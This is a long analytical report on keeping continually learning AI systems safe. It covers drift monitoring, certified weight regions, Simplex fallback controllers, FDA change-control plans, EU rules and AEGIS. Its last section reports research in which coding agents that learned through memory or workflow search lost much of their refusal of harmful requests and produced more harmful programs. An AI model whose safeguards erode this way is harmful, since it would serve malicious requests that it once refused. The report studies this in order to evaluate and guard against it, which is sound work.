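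They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The choice of second model affected the alarm time more than the method did. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with the strongest.

The new method's gains are useful but modest. It shortened the delay by 20 per cent on the images and 12 per cent on the questions, but the alarm still came hundreds of steps after the trouble began. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false alarm in up to a quarter of all runs, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas, they monitor the average loss since the start. Other work they cite, including a 2025 paper by Timans and colleagues, tests the current loss instead, which suits an operator worried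 about short failures.

### Late outcomes, rare failures and unmeasured properties

These methods can use only outcomes that are already known. In their study of bio-creep, Feng and colleagues describe GRAIL's blood test for cancer, whose developers check its results against diagnoses made within 30 months. If a company updated such a test every month, each version would be 30 versions out of date by the time its results were complete. Some outcomes are never known, because not every patient gets a definite diagnosis, and the test result itself may change what doctors do.

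Rare failures cause a different delay. Suppose one failure per million cases is acceptable and the true rate is two per million. A betting test designed for exactly this difference, with a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, takes about 7.8 million cases to raise the alarm, and about 15 failures happen in that time. If each failure is a death, people will probably have acted long before the alarm.

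A monitor also covers only what someone decided to measure. Suppose the error rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent in a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients. The overall rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the tolerance of every monitor described here. An operator could run a separate betting test for each of 20 such groups. To hold the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, each test would need to reach 400 units instead of 20. If the affected group were one of the 20, its test would still detect the rise after about 34 of its patients, or about 1,700 patients in all, using the bets from the earlier example.

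## Can learning be confined so that a guarantee survives it?

Tests and monitors catch a bad version only once it exists, but engineers can also try to rule out bad versions in advance. They choose a region in which every version meets the requirement, and build the system so that learning cannot take it out of that region once it is inside. Such a region is called an invariant set. The system then meets the requirement after any number of updates, and engineers don't need to know how fast or in which direction it will learn.

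The two-weight model that forgot half of task A shows how this works. After task A its weights are (1, 0). Its output on that task equals w₁, so if outputs between 0.8 and 1.2 are acceptable, w₁ must stay in that range, while w₂ may take any value. Training on task B lowers both weights equally until w₁ reaches 0.8, then lowers only w₂ and ends at (0.8, −0.8). The model now solves task B exactly, and its error on task A is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

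### A safe box for the weights

In a network with thousands of weights, the safe region is much harder to find. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues compute one automatically in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). They look for a connected set of weight settings, including the current one, in which an average penalty never exceeds a limit δ. In their experiments this average is the share of wrong answers, so a δ of 0.1 means at least 90 per cent accuracy on the earlier task. To keep the calculation manageable, they mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit.

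To check a box, they pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the outputs for every setting in the box at once. A test case counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for every other answer. A search alternately widens the box and adjusts a penalty for breaking the accuracy requirement, and a final check certifies the result. Any learning algorithm may then propose any update, and a program moves each weight that has left its range back to the end it crossed.

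The certificate covers accuracy on cases like those of the earlier task, whatever data the system learns from later. It doesn't cover the new task, and it no longer holds if the earlier task's population changes.

It also needs a deduction for sampling error. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a deduction of 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 test cases and 8.7 points with 200. The deduction is valid only if the test cases were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for held-out cases, but their written algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and to compute the box. A maker who followed the algorithm literally would need fresh cases for the final check.

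### How much can the system still learn?

Confining learning to a safe box can leave a system almost unable to learn. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits, and then two more while confined to its box. With the basic method, it got only 20 per cent of the new digits right, fewer than it would by guessing among the four. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most to the old digits, and searching for a box in the others, raised this to about 39 per cent. The best result was 73 per cent, when the search also used some data from the next task to identify the weights that task would need. A maker can collect such data only if they already know something about how the task will change.

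Further tasks reduce the room for learning, because the weights must stay inside every earlier task's box. Suppose the two-weight model, now at (0.8, −0.8), is allowed an error of up to 0.2 on task B. A box around its current weights can then let each weight move by up to 0.1. If a third task requires w₂ to be −1, the weights (1, −1) would solve all three tasks exactly, but the box stops w₂ at −0.9. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that storing old cases helps, because the program can then compute a new box around the current weights. Their version draws 200 stored cases per task, which would make the deduction 8.7 points.

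Deep networks are harder to confine. If each of ten layers could scale its input by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the final output could be between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value. The calculated range is even wider because the calculation treats quantities that move together as independent. The early layers may therefore be almost frozen. In the tests on colour photographs and on language models, the team trained and certified only a small classifier on top of a fixed network. This may be enough for a maker who wants to adjust a product's last step, but the tests don't show that a whole large network can learn safely.

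### Learning between the rounding steps

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confines billions of weights, but with a different guarantee, that the original compressed weights can be recovered after learning. Companies often release language models in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Each code covers a range of values, which the paper calls a cell. If neighbouring codes stand for 0, 0.1 and 0.2, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. Learning can move the weight within that cell, and rounding it again will return the original code.

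The method writes each weight as

w = ŵ + M · tanh(z)

Here ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell minus a small margin, and z is the number training produces. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell. The operator keeps the update in a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model exactly.

The guarantee is that the original file stays recoverable, which is useful to anyone who has tested or approved it, but this does not limit how the updated model behaves. In one experiment, after training had gone badly wrong, the team moved every weight back inside its cell. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was still 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for the released model.

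The fullest test used a published model with 8 billion parameters. The team taught it six sets of facts in turn, replaying earlier material and renewing the file after every second set. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier set. All 6.9 billion confined weights returned the right codes at every step. But the share of new facts it learned fell from 76 to 38 per cent in one run and from 82 to 45 per cent in the other. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points over the cycle, 8.2 of them after the first set.

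The room for learning also shrinks, because each update starts from the weights the last one left. In a smaller model, each update typically left about 80 per cent of the previous room, so ten updates would leave about 11 per cent. *In-Cell Learning* points out that such a system runs out of room while still passing every check. An operator who watched only the checks would not notice that it had stopped learning.

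Renewal restores the room by rounding the current weights to new codes, which creates a new file. In the larger model, it changed about a third of the codes. Averaged over five renewals in three runs, it lowered scores on a set of standard tests by 0.8 points. The team has not shown that an operator can repeat this cycle of writing and renewing without limit, which is the last of the eight steps in its case for lifelong learning. Over nine renewals in one sequence, the scale of the codes grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off.

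Evidence on long sequences is still limited. Most sequences were run only once, and all six tasks in each came from the same source, so none tested a change of subject. The tasks also taught only facts, not skills. In two other runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update, which the team attributes to a numerical event at the cell's edge. The proof holds only if the numbers are stored precisely enough, so an operator still has to check the weights after each update.

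### A simple controller that can take over

Changes between versions of a controller can cause instability even when every version is stable on its own. Engineers therefore often confine the machine's behaviour instead of the controller's weights.

The best-known method is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they run. The module switches to the simple controller when the high-performance controller's actions may become unsafe. It can switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

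*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose simple controller brakes as hard as it can. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). The recoverable region is the set of states from which the rover can still stop in time, and the module must switch to this controller before the rover leaves that region.

Suppose the rover travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The module checks every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, the learning controller could accelerate at up to 3 m/s², which would take the rover another metre and raise its speed to 10.3 metres per second. It would then need 10.6 metres to stop. The module must therefore apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is within about 11.6 metres.

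This rule works for any learning controller, including one that has learned nothing or one that steers toward the obstacle. But the rule relies on the designer's model of the rover and its surroundings. The table shows what happens if the obstacle is just over 11.6 metres away at one check, the learner then accelerates, and the module brakes at the next check.

| Error in the model | Closing speed at impact |
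|---|---|
| None | the rover stops just in time |
| The ground is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² | 6.5 m/s |
| The brakes act 0.2 seconds late | 4.5 m/s |
| The sensor reads one metre too far | 3.2 m/s |
| The obstacle moves towards the rover at 1 m/s | 4.8 m/s |

A designer who expects wet ground can move the boundary out to 18.7 metres, but the rover then has to brake much earlier on dry ground too. People often let a controller learn because they expect the machine to wear, suffer damage or meet new conditions. Those changes can also make the model behind the fallback wrong. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) claims safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds. Its verified controller relies on a physical model of the plant, so the claim can hold only while that model is accurate enough.

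### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the learner's commands gradually instead of switching it off. The usual tool is a control barrier function, B, which Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define by three conditions. B is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, its rate of change must satisfy

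B' + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but it cannot fall at all once it reaches zero. The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant set.

For the rover, let B be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, and let α(B) = B. At 10 m/s, the condition allows the learner full acceleration 30 metres from the obstacle but none at 20 metres. It requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 15 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres. The filter passes on any command that meets these limits and otherwise substitutes the nearest one that does. The filter depends on the same model as the switching rule.

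For complicated machines, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, and must then prove that the network meets the conditions. Checking every combination of 100 values for each of six state variables would mean checking a trillion points. Henzinger and colleagues instead check only the states that the machine could reach in the near future, and repeat the check as the machine runs. If the check fails, their monitor can trigger a fail-safe.

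The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, which makes it attractive when the controller keeps changing. However, its calculation of reachable states must cover anything the controller might do. If the rover needs two seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds, before the next reading. Each check gives only a short guarantee, which the monitor must keep renewing, so the operator still needs a fail-safe in case a renewal fails.

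### Watching the learning itself

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues proposed the two monitors for NASA's flight network because they wanted to detect bad learning before it affected the controls. Their novelty detector draws a boundary around data from normal flight. The simplest boundary is the smallest sphere that contains all the data points, but the team used a more flexible shape, fitted to 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated flight. The detector rates a new point as more unusual the further it lies outside the boundary.

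The other monitor tracks four numbers that measure how far the network's internal map is from the data it is learning. They are based on the idea of a Lyapunov function and should fall towards zero as learning settles. In a long run, they could show that a network keeps changing without improving.

The team tested the monitors in an F-15 simulator with two failures: a left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees and the loss of half the right aileron. The novelty detector responded to both and gave higher readings for the aileron. The four numbers jumped when each failure began. They fell back close to zero within about 50 readings, or two and a half seconds, after the stabilator failure, and took longer after the aileron failure.

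These results show that the monitors can detect a sudden failure and follow a successful recovery. The network settled in both runs, so neither tested whether the monitors would detect learning that never settles. The tests also covered only one of the system's five networks. If the four numbers reach zero, the network fits its data, but the aircraft may still handle badly.

The team suggested using the novelty detector to decide which data may enter the network, but the network is meant to learn from a damaged aircraft, whose data are unusual. Blocking all unusual data would make the system safer only by preventing the adaptation it was built for. Someone has to decide which unusual data reflect a real change and which come from a broken sensor.

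### Combining the parts

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, combine monitoring and retraining in one architecture. They work for the US Navy and want software to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Several image classifiers each give an answer, and a manager program weights the answers by each classifier's estimated reliability. A detector checks for changes in the images, and a monitor checks whether the system meets its requirements. The monitor can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.

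Each classifier keeps a reserve set of weights alongside the set that is learning. The new weights replace the reserve only if they meet the performance standards and, where the operator requires it, a person approves. A predictor is meant to simulate future conditions, and a certifier is meant to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements.

The team tested the system on images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees identified every digit correctly between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent between 90 and 120. Retraining kept accuracy higher in a test the team calls slow change, but made little difference in one it calls fast. However, the paper lists the fast change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20, so speed alone may not explain the results. The team ran each test only three times.

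The monitor could not measure accuracy during use, because nobody supplies correct answers for live images. It relied instead on the trust scores, which tended to fall when accuracy fell, so it could miss a classifier that was confidently wrong. Goodman and colleagues left tests of the predictor and certifier for later, so the experiments support the monitoring and retraining parts but not yet any claim about a future period.

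### When the boundary is in the wrong place

All these methods require someone to choose a boundary before knowing what conditions the system will face. In a few cases the designers can specify every correct answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A table holds the right advice for every encounter on a fixed grid, but it takes too much memory. They compress it into a neural network that reproduces at least 97 per cent of the entries, and store the exceptions separately. The combined system matches the table at every grid point. But the network is locked, and any change it learned in flight could only move it away from the table.

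Confinement usually requires much less than a complete specification. The rover's braking rule specifies when to stop following the learner and leaves open which route is best. This is an advantage over predicting the trajectory, because the designer can describe a danger without knowing what the system will learn. However, many dangers are harder to describe than a collision. For example, nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to bad advice.

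The boundary may also exclude behaviour the system turns out to need. For example, a cap of 10 on a controller's gain kept it from ever stabilising a machine that needed a gain above 12. The maker can then approve a wider region, but only with new evidence. Confinement saves work if one approved region lasts for many updates. In the test with 8 billion parameters, the operator issued a new file after every second update, so the saving was modest.

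There may also be no fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a rover can, and control laws designed for an intact aircraft may fail after serious damage, which is when pilots would most want an adaptive controller. The usual approach is to allow learning only where a fallback works, as the NF-15B team did by limiting the networks to certain flight conditions. This is sensible for a trial, but it rules out some of the emergencies that justify the learning.

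Finally, the certified property may not be the one that matters. A maker could certify more properties, but each one shrinks the region and requires its own data. Suppose a hospital wants a certificate that accuracy will stay above 90 per cent in each of 20 patient groups, and has 200 test cases per group. To be 95 per cent confident about all 20 groups at once using Hoeffding's inequality, it would have to deduct 12.2 percentage points from each measured accuracy, so even a perfect score would certify only 87.8 per cent. An exact calculation would certify about 97 per cent after a perfect score, but every version in the box would have to answer all 200 cases correctly in every group, which could leave the system almost no room to learn.

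## What do regulators require of systems that change after approval?

Regulators, like engineers who confine a learning system, have to set limits before anyone knows what the system will need to learn. Some avoid the problem by approving only locked versions. The most developed alternative is in medicine, where a manufacturer gets approval for a list of future changes along with the product.

### Approving changes in advance

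In the United States, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must normally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law of December 2022 makes an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's current guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. It followed a version that the FDA issued in December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the current text, which has the same three parts as the 2024 version:

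- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It says how often changes will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change. It includes the results that a change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination.

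The changes should be few, specific and testable, and the device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA's examples in the 2024 version include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and adding support for other makes of scanner. Brown and Szewczyk report some of the examples in the current text. The maker of patient-monitoring software could retrain it to reduce false alarms but could not add a new kind of prediction. The maker of a skin-lesion tool could extend it to more smartphones with good enough cameras but could not start offering it directly to patients.

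Keeping the intended use the same only weakly limits what the system does. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, from a UK government programme for testing medical AI, notes that retraining may affect clinical results in ways that are not immediately apparent, since the device's purpose may not have changed. The tests in the protocol therefore have to provide most of the protection.

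In the 2024 version, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This is stricter than either Baseline or Reset, the two simplest policies in the study of bio-creep by Feng and colleagues, but it still allows a device to lose its gains gradually. Suppose a device's accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, and each comparison allows a loss of one point. Eleven updates that each lose one point would all pass both comparisons and bring accuracy down to 79 per cent. Comparing each update with every earlier version would stop the decline at 89 per cent.

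If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test the change again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a computer fault, but it also gives a bad update a second chance to pass by luck.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

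The law also limits how far changes can build up from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new device must be equivalent to the version that the FDA approved before those changes. But once the FDA clears the updated version in a later application, other manufacturers can use that version for comparison. When reviewing such an application, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether the changes made under the plan were adequate, but it does look at the device's current performance.

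### Automatic updates

The FDA does not rule out learning in use. Its 2024 version covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", and allows for updates at any frequency from less than once a year to continuously. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the current text also covers automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. However, in the 2024 version the FDA describes automatic updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit their range and discuss them with its staff early.

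The safe boxes for network weights described earlier are one way to set such a boundary. Testing is harder to arrange. For a quarterly update, a manufacturer can collect fresh cases and compare the new version with two older ones. A system that changes after every patient would need an automatic test each time, or proof that every setting within its boundary is acceptable. Local updates make testing even harder, because each hospital's copy changes differently and the hospital may have only its own patients as test cases.

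Carvalho (2025) counts only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices with FDA approval, or about 1.5 per cent, as having a change control plan by the end of 2024. This is an early count, since the FDA had issued its guidance on these plans only that December.

### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA, a US company, has published a test of one update under such a plan. Its product, Fibresolve, examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

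The plan required version 2, like version 1, to have a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. The team also had to show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
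| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 met the requirements on the full group, but it classified only six more patients correctly than version 1. It detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease instead of 34, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217 instead of 188. The two versions gave different results for ten patients. Judging by the published figures, version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also found no significant difference, but they report a p-value of 1.00, which would mean no sign of a difference. Their test seems to have compared how many patients each version flagged (63 in both cases)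 rather than how often each was right.

Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans. The results from this smaller group of scans alone do not establish that version 2 meets the required specificity of 80 per cent, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 76 to 90 per cent.

On this test set, the fixed minimum for sensitivity was stricter than the 10-point margin. To show a sensitivity above 30 per cent at a 5 per cent error rate, a version has to detect about 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 detected 34, so an update that missed two more would probably have failed. The margin alone would probably have allowed four more misses. A fixed minimum also limits bio-creep, because it stays the same when a new version replaces the old one. But with a much larger test set, sensitivity could fall almost to 30 per cent before an update failed.

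A single update is weak evidence about a long series of updates. IMVARIA had already validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing them is a good way to measure the difference between the two versions, but the team acknowledges that it is not an independent check. Using these patients again for versions 3, 4 and 5 would create the problem of reused test data described earlier. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they are also poor evidence about today's patients and scanners.

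Fibresolve also did not learn from its own use. The developers trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1 and then locked it. The plan usefully gave them a quicker way to release a second locked product, but the case provides no evidence about continuous learning.

### Locked algorithms in China and a gap in Europe

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, requires algorithms to stay unchanged while in use. A manufacturer can still retrain its system away from patients and release the result as an update. Hospitals therefore know which version they are using, but a device is not allowed to adapt to a hospital's own patients during use.

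The European Union's main law for medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, requires manufacturers to assess a device before sale and to keep monitoring its risks and benefits afterwards. But *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that no EU instrument is equivalent to the FDA's plan.

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the Medical Device Regulation to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 43 requires a new assessment of such a system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

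This wording appears to permit learning in use, but Afdideh and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a substantial modification. Nobody can list the future settings of a learning network, so a provider could instead describe limits on the network's behaviour. Regulators would then have to decide whether that description is specific enough. Medical manufacturers must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which may require a new assessment of a change even when the AI Act does not.

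Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. These requirements would probably cover a hospital model that learns from the deaths of patients whom doctors refused to treat because of its outputs. It is less clear whether they cover an accurate prediction that causes the outcome it predicts, as in the loan example.

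The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Turning the rules into decisions

Afdideh and colleagues argue that neither the US nor the EU framework specifies which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. They designed AEGIS, a set of procedures and software for managing updates, to fill this gap. After each round of retraining, AEGIS approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. Separately, it raises an alarm if the version already in use seems to be at risk. This improves on a simple pass or fail because both versions may be bad, in which case going back to the old one doesn't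 solve the problem.

The team first tested AEGIS on ten retrainings of a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. AEGIS approved the first five updates, which used ordinary data from one hospital. The team set up the other five to trigger particular decisions, so those results mainly show that the rules work as written.

AEGIS's decision to approve the eighth update is hard to defend. It was supposed to send an update for clinical review if sensitivity fell more than 1.5 points below the original program's 72.3 per cent. It sent the seventh update for review at 70.2 per cent, but approved the eighth at 69.7 per cent while raising an alarm about the version in use. Afdideh and colleagues note that without the alarm rule, the eighth update would have gone to clinical review too. An alarm may be a good reason to replace the old version quickly, but it does not improve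 the new one.

A further test used real differences between two hospitals. AEGIS detected the change in every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, but in 11 per cent of batches of 200 and none of the batches of 100. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the first hospital, though by the rule of three this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The detector uses only the patients' data, so it would miss a new treatment that changed the outcomes of otherwise similar patients.

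The second application was a program that outlines brain tumours on scans. Its score measures how well its outlines overlap with the correct ones, and 1 is a perfect match. The seventh update scored 0.742. AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, because each new version had to do at least as well as the last one approved. Afdideh and colleagues found that AEGIS would have approved all five if the rule had allowed a loss of slightly more than 0.019 each time. Bio-creep would then have lowered the score by 0.044 in total, more than twice the loss allowed for a single update.

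The strict rule may also have led AEGIS to keep an older version when a newer one would have served current patients better. The scores above all come from one fixed set of images. On the newest images in each round, the first four rejected versions scored between 0.900 and 0.931, compared with 0.892 for the seventh update. These figures are not strictly comparable because the images differed from round to round.

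Afdideh and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They chose the thresholds for illustration and have not tried AEGIS in a working hospital.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities have written rules mainly for systems that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set a similar limit when drafting ARP6983/ED-324, their joint standard for aviation AI. Neither document covers learning in flight, so a manufacturer cannot use either to show that such learning is safe.

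The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves the question more open. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and treats them as needing different kinds of assurance. The study the FAA sponsored in 2016 had already proposed methods for assuring learning AI and recommended more research.

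For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates after sale. Manufacturers must have a system for managing updates and must track which software version each approval covers. If an update affects the basis of the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. These rules suit a carmaker that retrains its software centrally and sends out a new version, but they are a poor fit for a car that adjusts its own driving a little on every trip, because the authority would have no separate update to examine.

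### What locking preserves and what it costs

The main argument for locking a system is that everyone knows the version in use is the one that passed the tests and won the regulator's approval. That version also builds up a growing record of safe operation, and investigators can run it again after an accident. If a device has changed a little after every patient, they may be unable to reconstruct the version involved unless the maker has saved every state.

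But an approval is based on how a device performed on the patients in its tests, and patients and treatments change. In Feng's study of intensive-care records, for example, the locked program got worse over the years without updates.

Regulators may also fail to notice such a decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI devices in the United States between 2010 and 2023. The FDA's database records individual events, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. This gap is substantial because the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, most of them locked.

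Neither argument holds for every device. Locking makes most sense where conditions change slowly or where a bad update could kill people before anyone noticed. Where conditions change quickly, a regulator should compare a proposed update with the locked version's current performance, which may have declined since approval. The FDA's plans let a manufacturer replace a declining version without a new application, but only if it foresaw the change. If a new disease or treatment requires a different change, the declining version may have to stay in use while the manufacturer prepares another application and the FDA reviews it.

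## Do safety evaluations of AI models and agents hold once they learn in use?

Locking the weights of a program that reads scans fixes almost everything about how it will read the next scan. Locking the weights of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, fixes much less of its behaviour, because that also depends on the text it receives. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example by running code or using websites. When an agent reads notes it saved during earlier work, they become part of the text the model receives, so they can change its behaviour even when its weights are locked.

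### Which products learn after release?

The leading models do not appear to change their weights in use. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2026, explains that developers freeze a model's weights at release, so a user's praise or criticism does not change them. Anthropic's Claude seems to remember its users because the product stores information from their chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still called current language models largely static in June 2026. A 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint also treats models that adjust their own weights in use as not yet released.

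When a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders cannot fully confirm that its safety evaluations still hold once it learns in use. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared several company-hosted models in *Thomson* and could not rule out that the providers were routing requests in ways a customer cannot see.

Some systems come closer to learning in use. Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool, gets new weights every couple of hours, and they stay fixed in between. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens.

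People disagree about why the main weights stay frozen. Goemans and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting. The Mint columnist, a lawyer who writes about technology policy, thinks the remaining obstacle is probably concern about safety. Transformer gives some support to both views, describing forgetting as unsolved in large models and noting that malicious users could easily teach racism to a model that learned from every rating. If forgetting is the main obstacle, a better algorithm could change the situation quickly. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

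### How an agent changes itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four parts: a model M, a memory, a set of tools T and a workflow W, which is the sequence of steps the agent follows. After each task, an update rule f takes the current parts, a record τ of what the agent did, and some feedback r, and produces the next version:

(M, memory, T, W)′ = f((M, memory, T, W), τ, r)

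Designers usually choose f to make the agent succeed at as many tasks as possible, a goal that doesn't include safety unless someone adds it.

The simplest way for an agent to learn in use is through memory. After each task, the program saves a record of it or a lesson drawn from it, then adds that to the text the model reads when a similar task comes up. An agent can also build tools by saving code it wrote for one job and reusing it for others. Finally, a program can change the agent's workflow by rewriting its instructions or steps, testing the variants and keeping the one that scores best.

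The last route changes the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a June 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a language model that writes training notes for itself and uses them to update its weights. Mint reports that a model with a billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70 per cent. It also reports that, in a separate test, a larger model's own notes were better training material for it than notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A test on those puzzles before the self-training would have given the smaller model a score of zero. But success on one set of puzzles does not show that a small model can acquire any ability this way, and neither test measured whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards.

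### Refusals before and after learning

Shao and colleagues tested this for all four routes. Their clearest result concerns SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts. It worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds with its weights fixed. The team then added its saved strategies to the prompt and asked it for harmful programs. In a separate experiment, they ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, for 20 iterations on ordinary coding problems. The table shows the responses to harmful requests before and after.

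| What changed | Amount of learning | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful success before | Harmful success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 3 rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 20 iterations | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

SE-Agent would have passed almost any release test for refusals, but after three rounds of fixing bugs, its refusals fell by nearly half. However, the experiment compared the agent using its saved strategies only with the agent using no memory, so it cannot show whether the content of those strategies caused the drop or whether any long block of coding advice would have had the same effect.

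The AFlow result probably arose because the winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then picked the best answer. This is a sensible way to write code, and a reviewer reading the new workflow would have seen nothing dangerous in it. But Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, including harmful ones. If each attempt had independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would have refused only 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent the team measured. This calculation is only suggestive, because attempts at the same request probably agree more often than independent attempts would.

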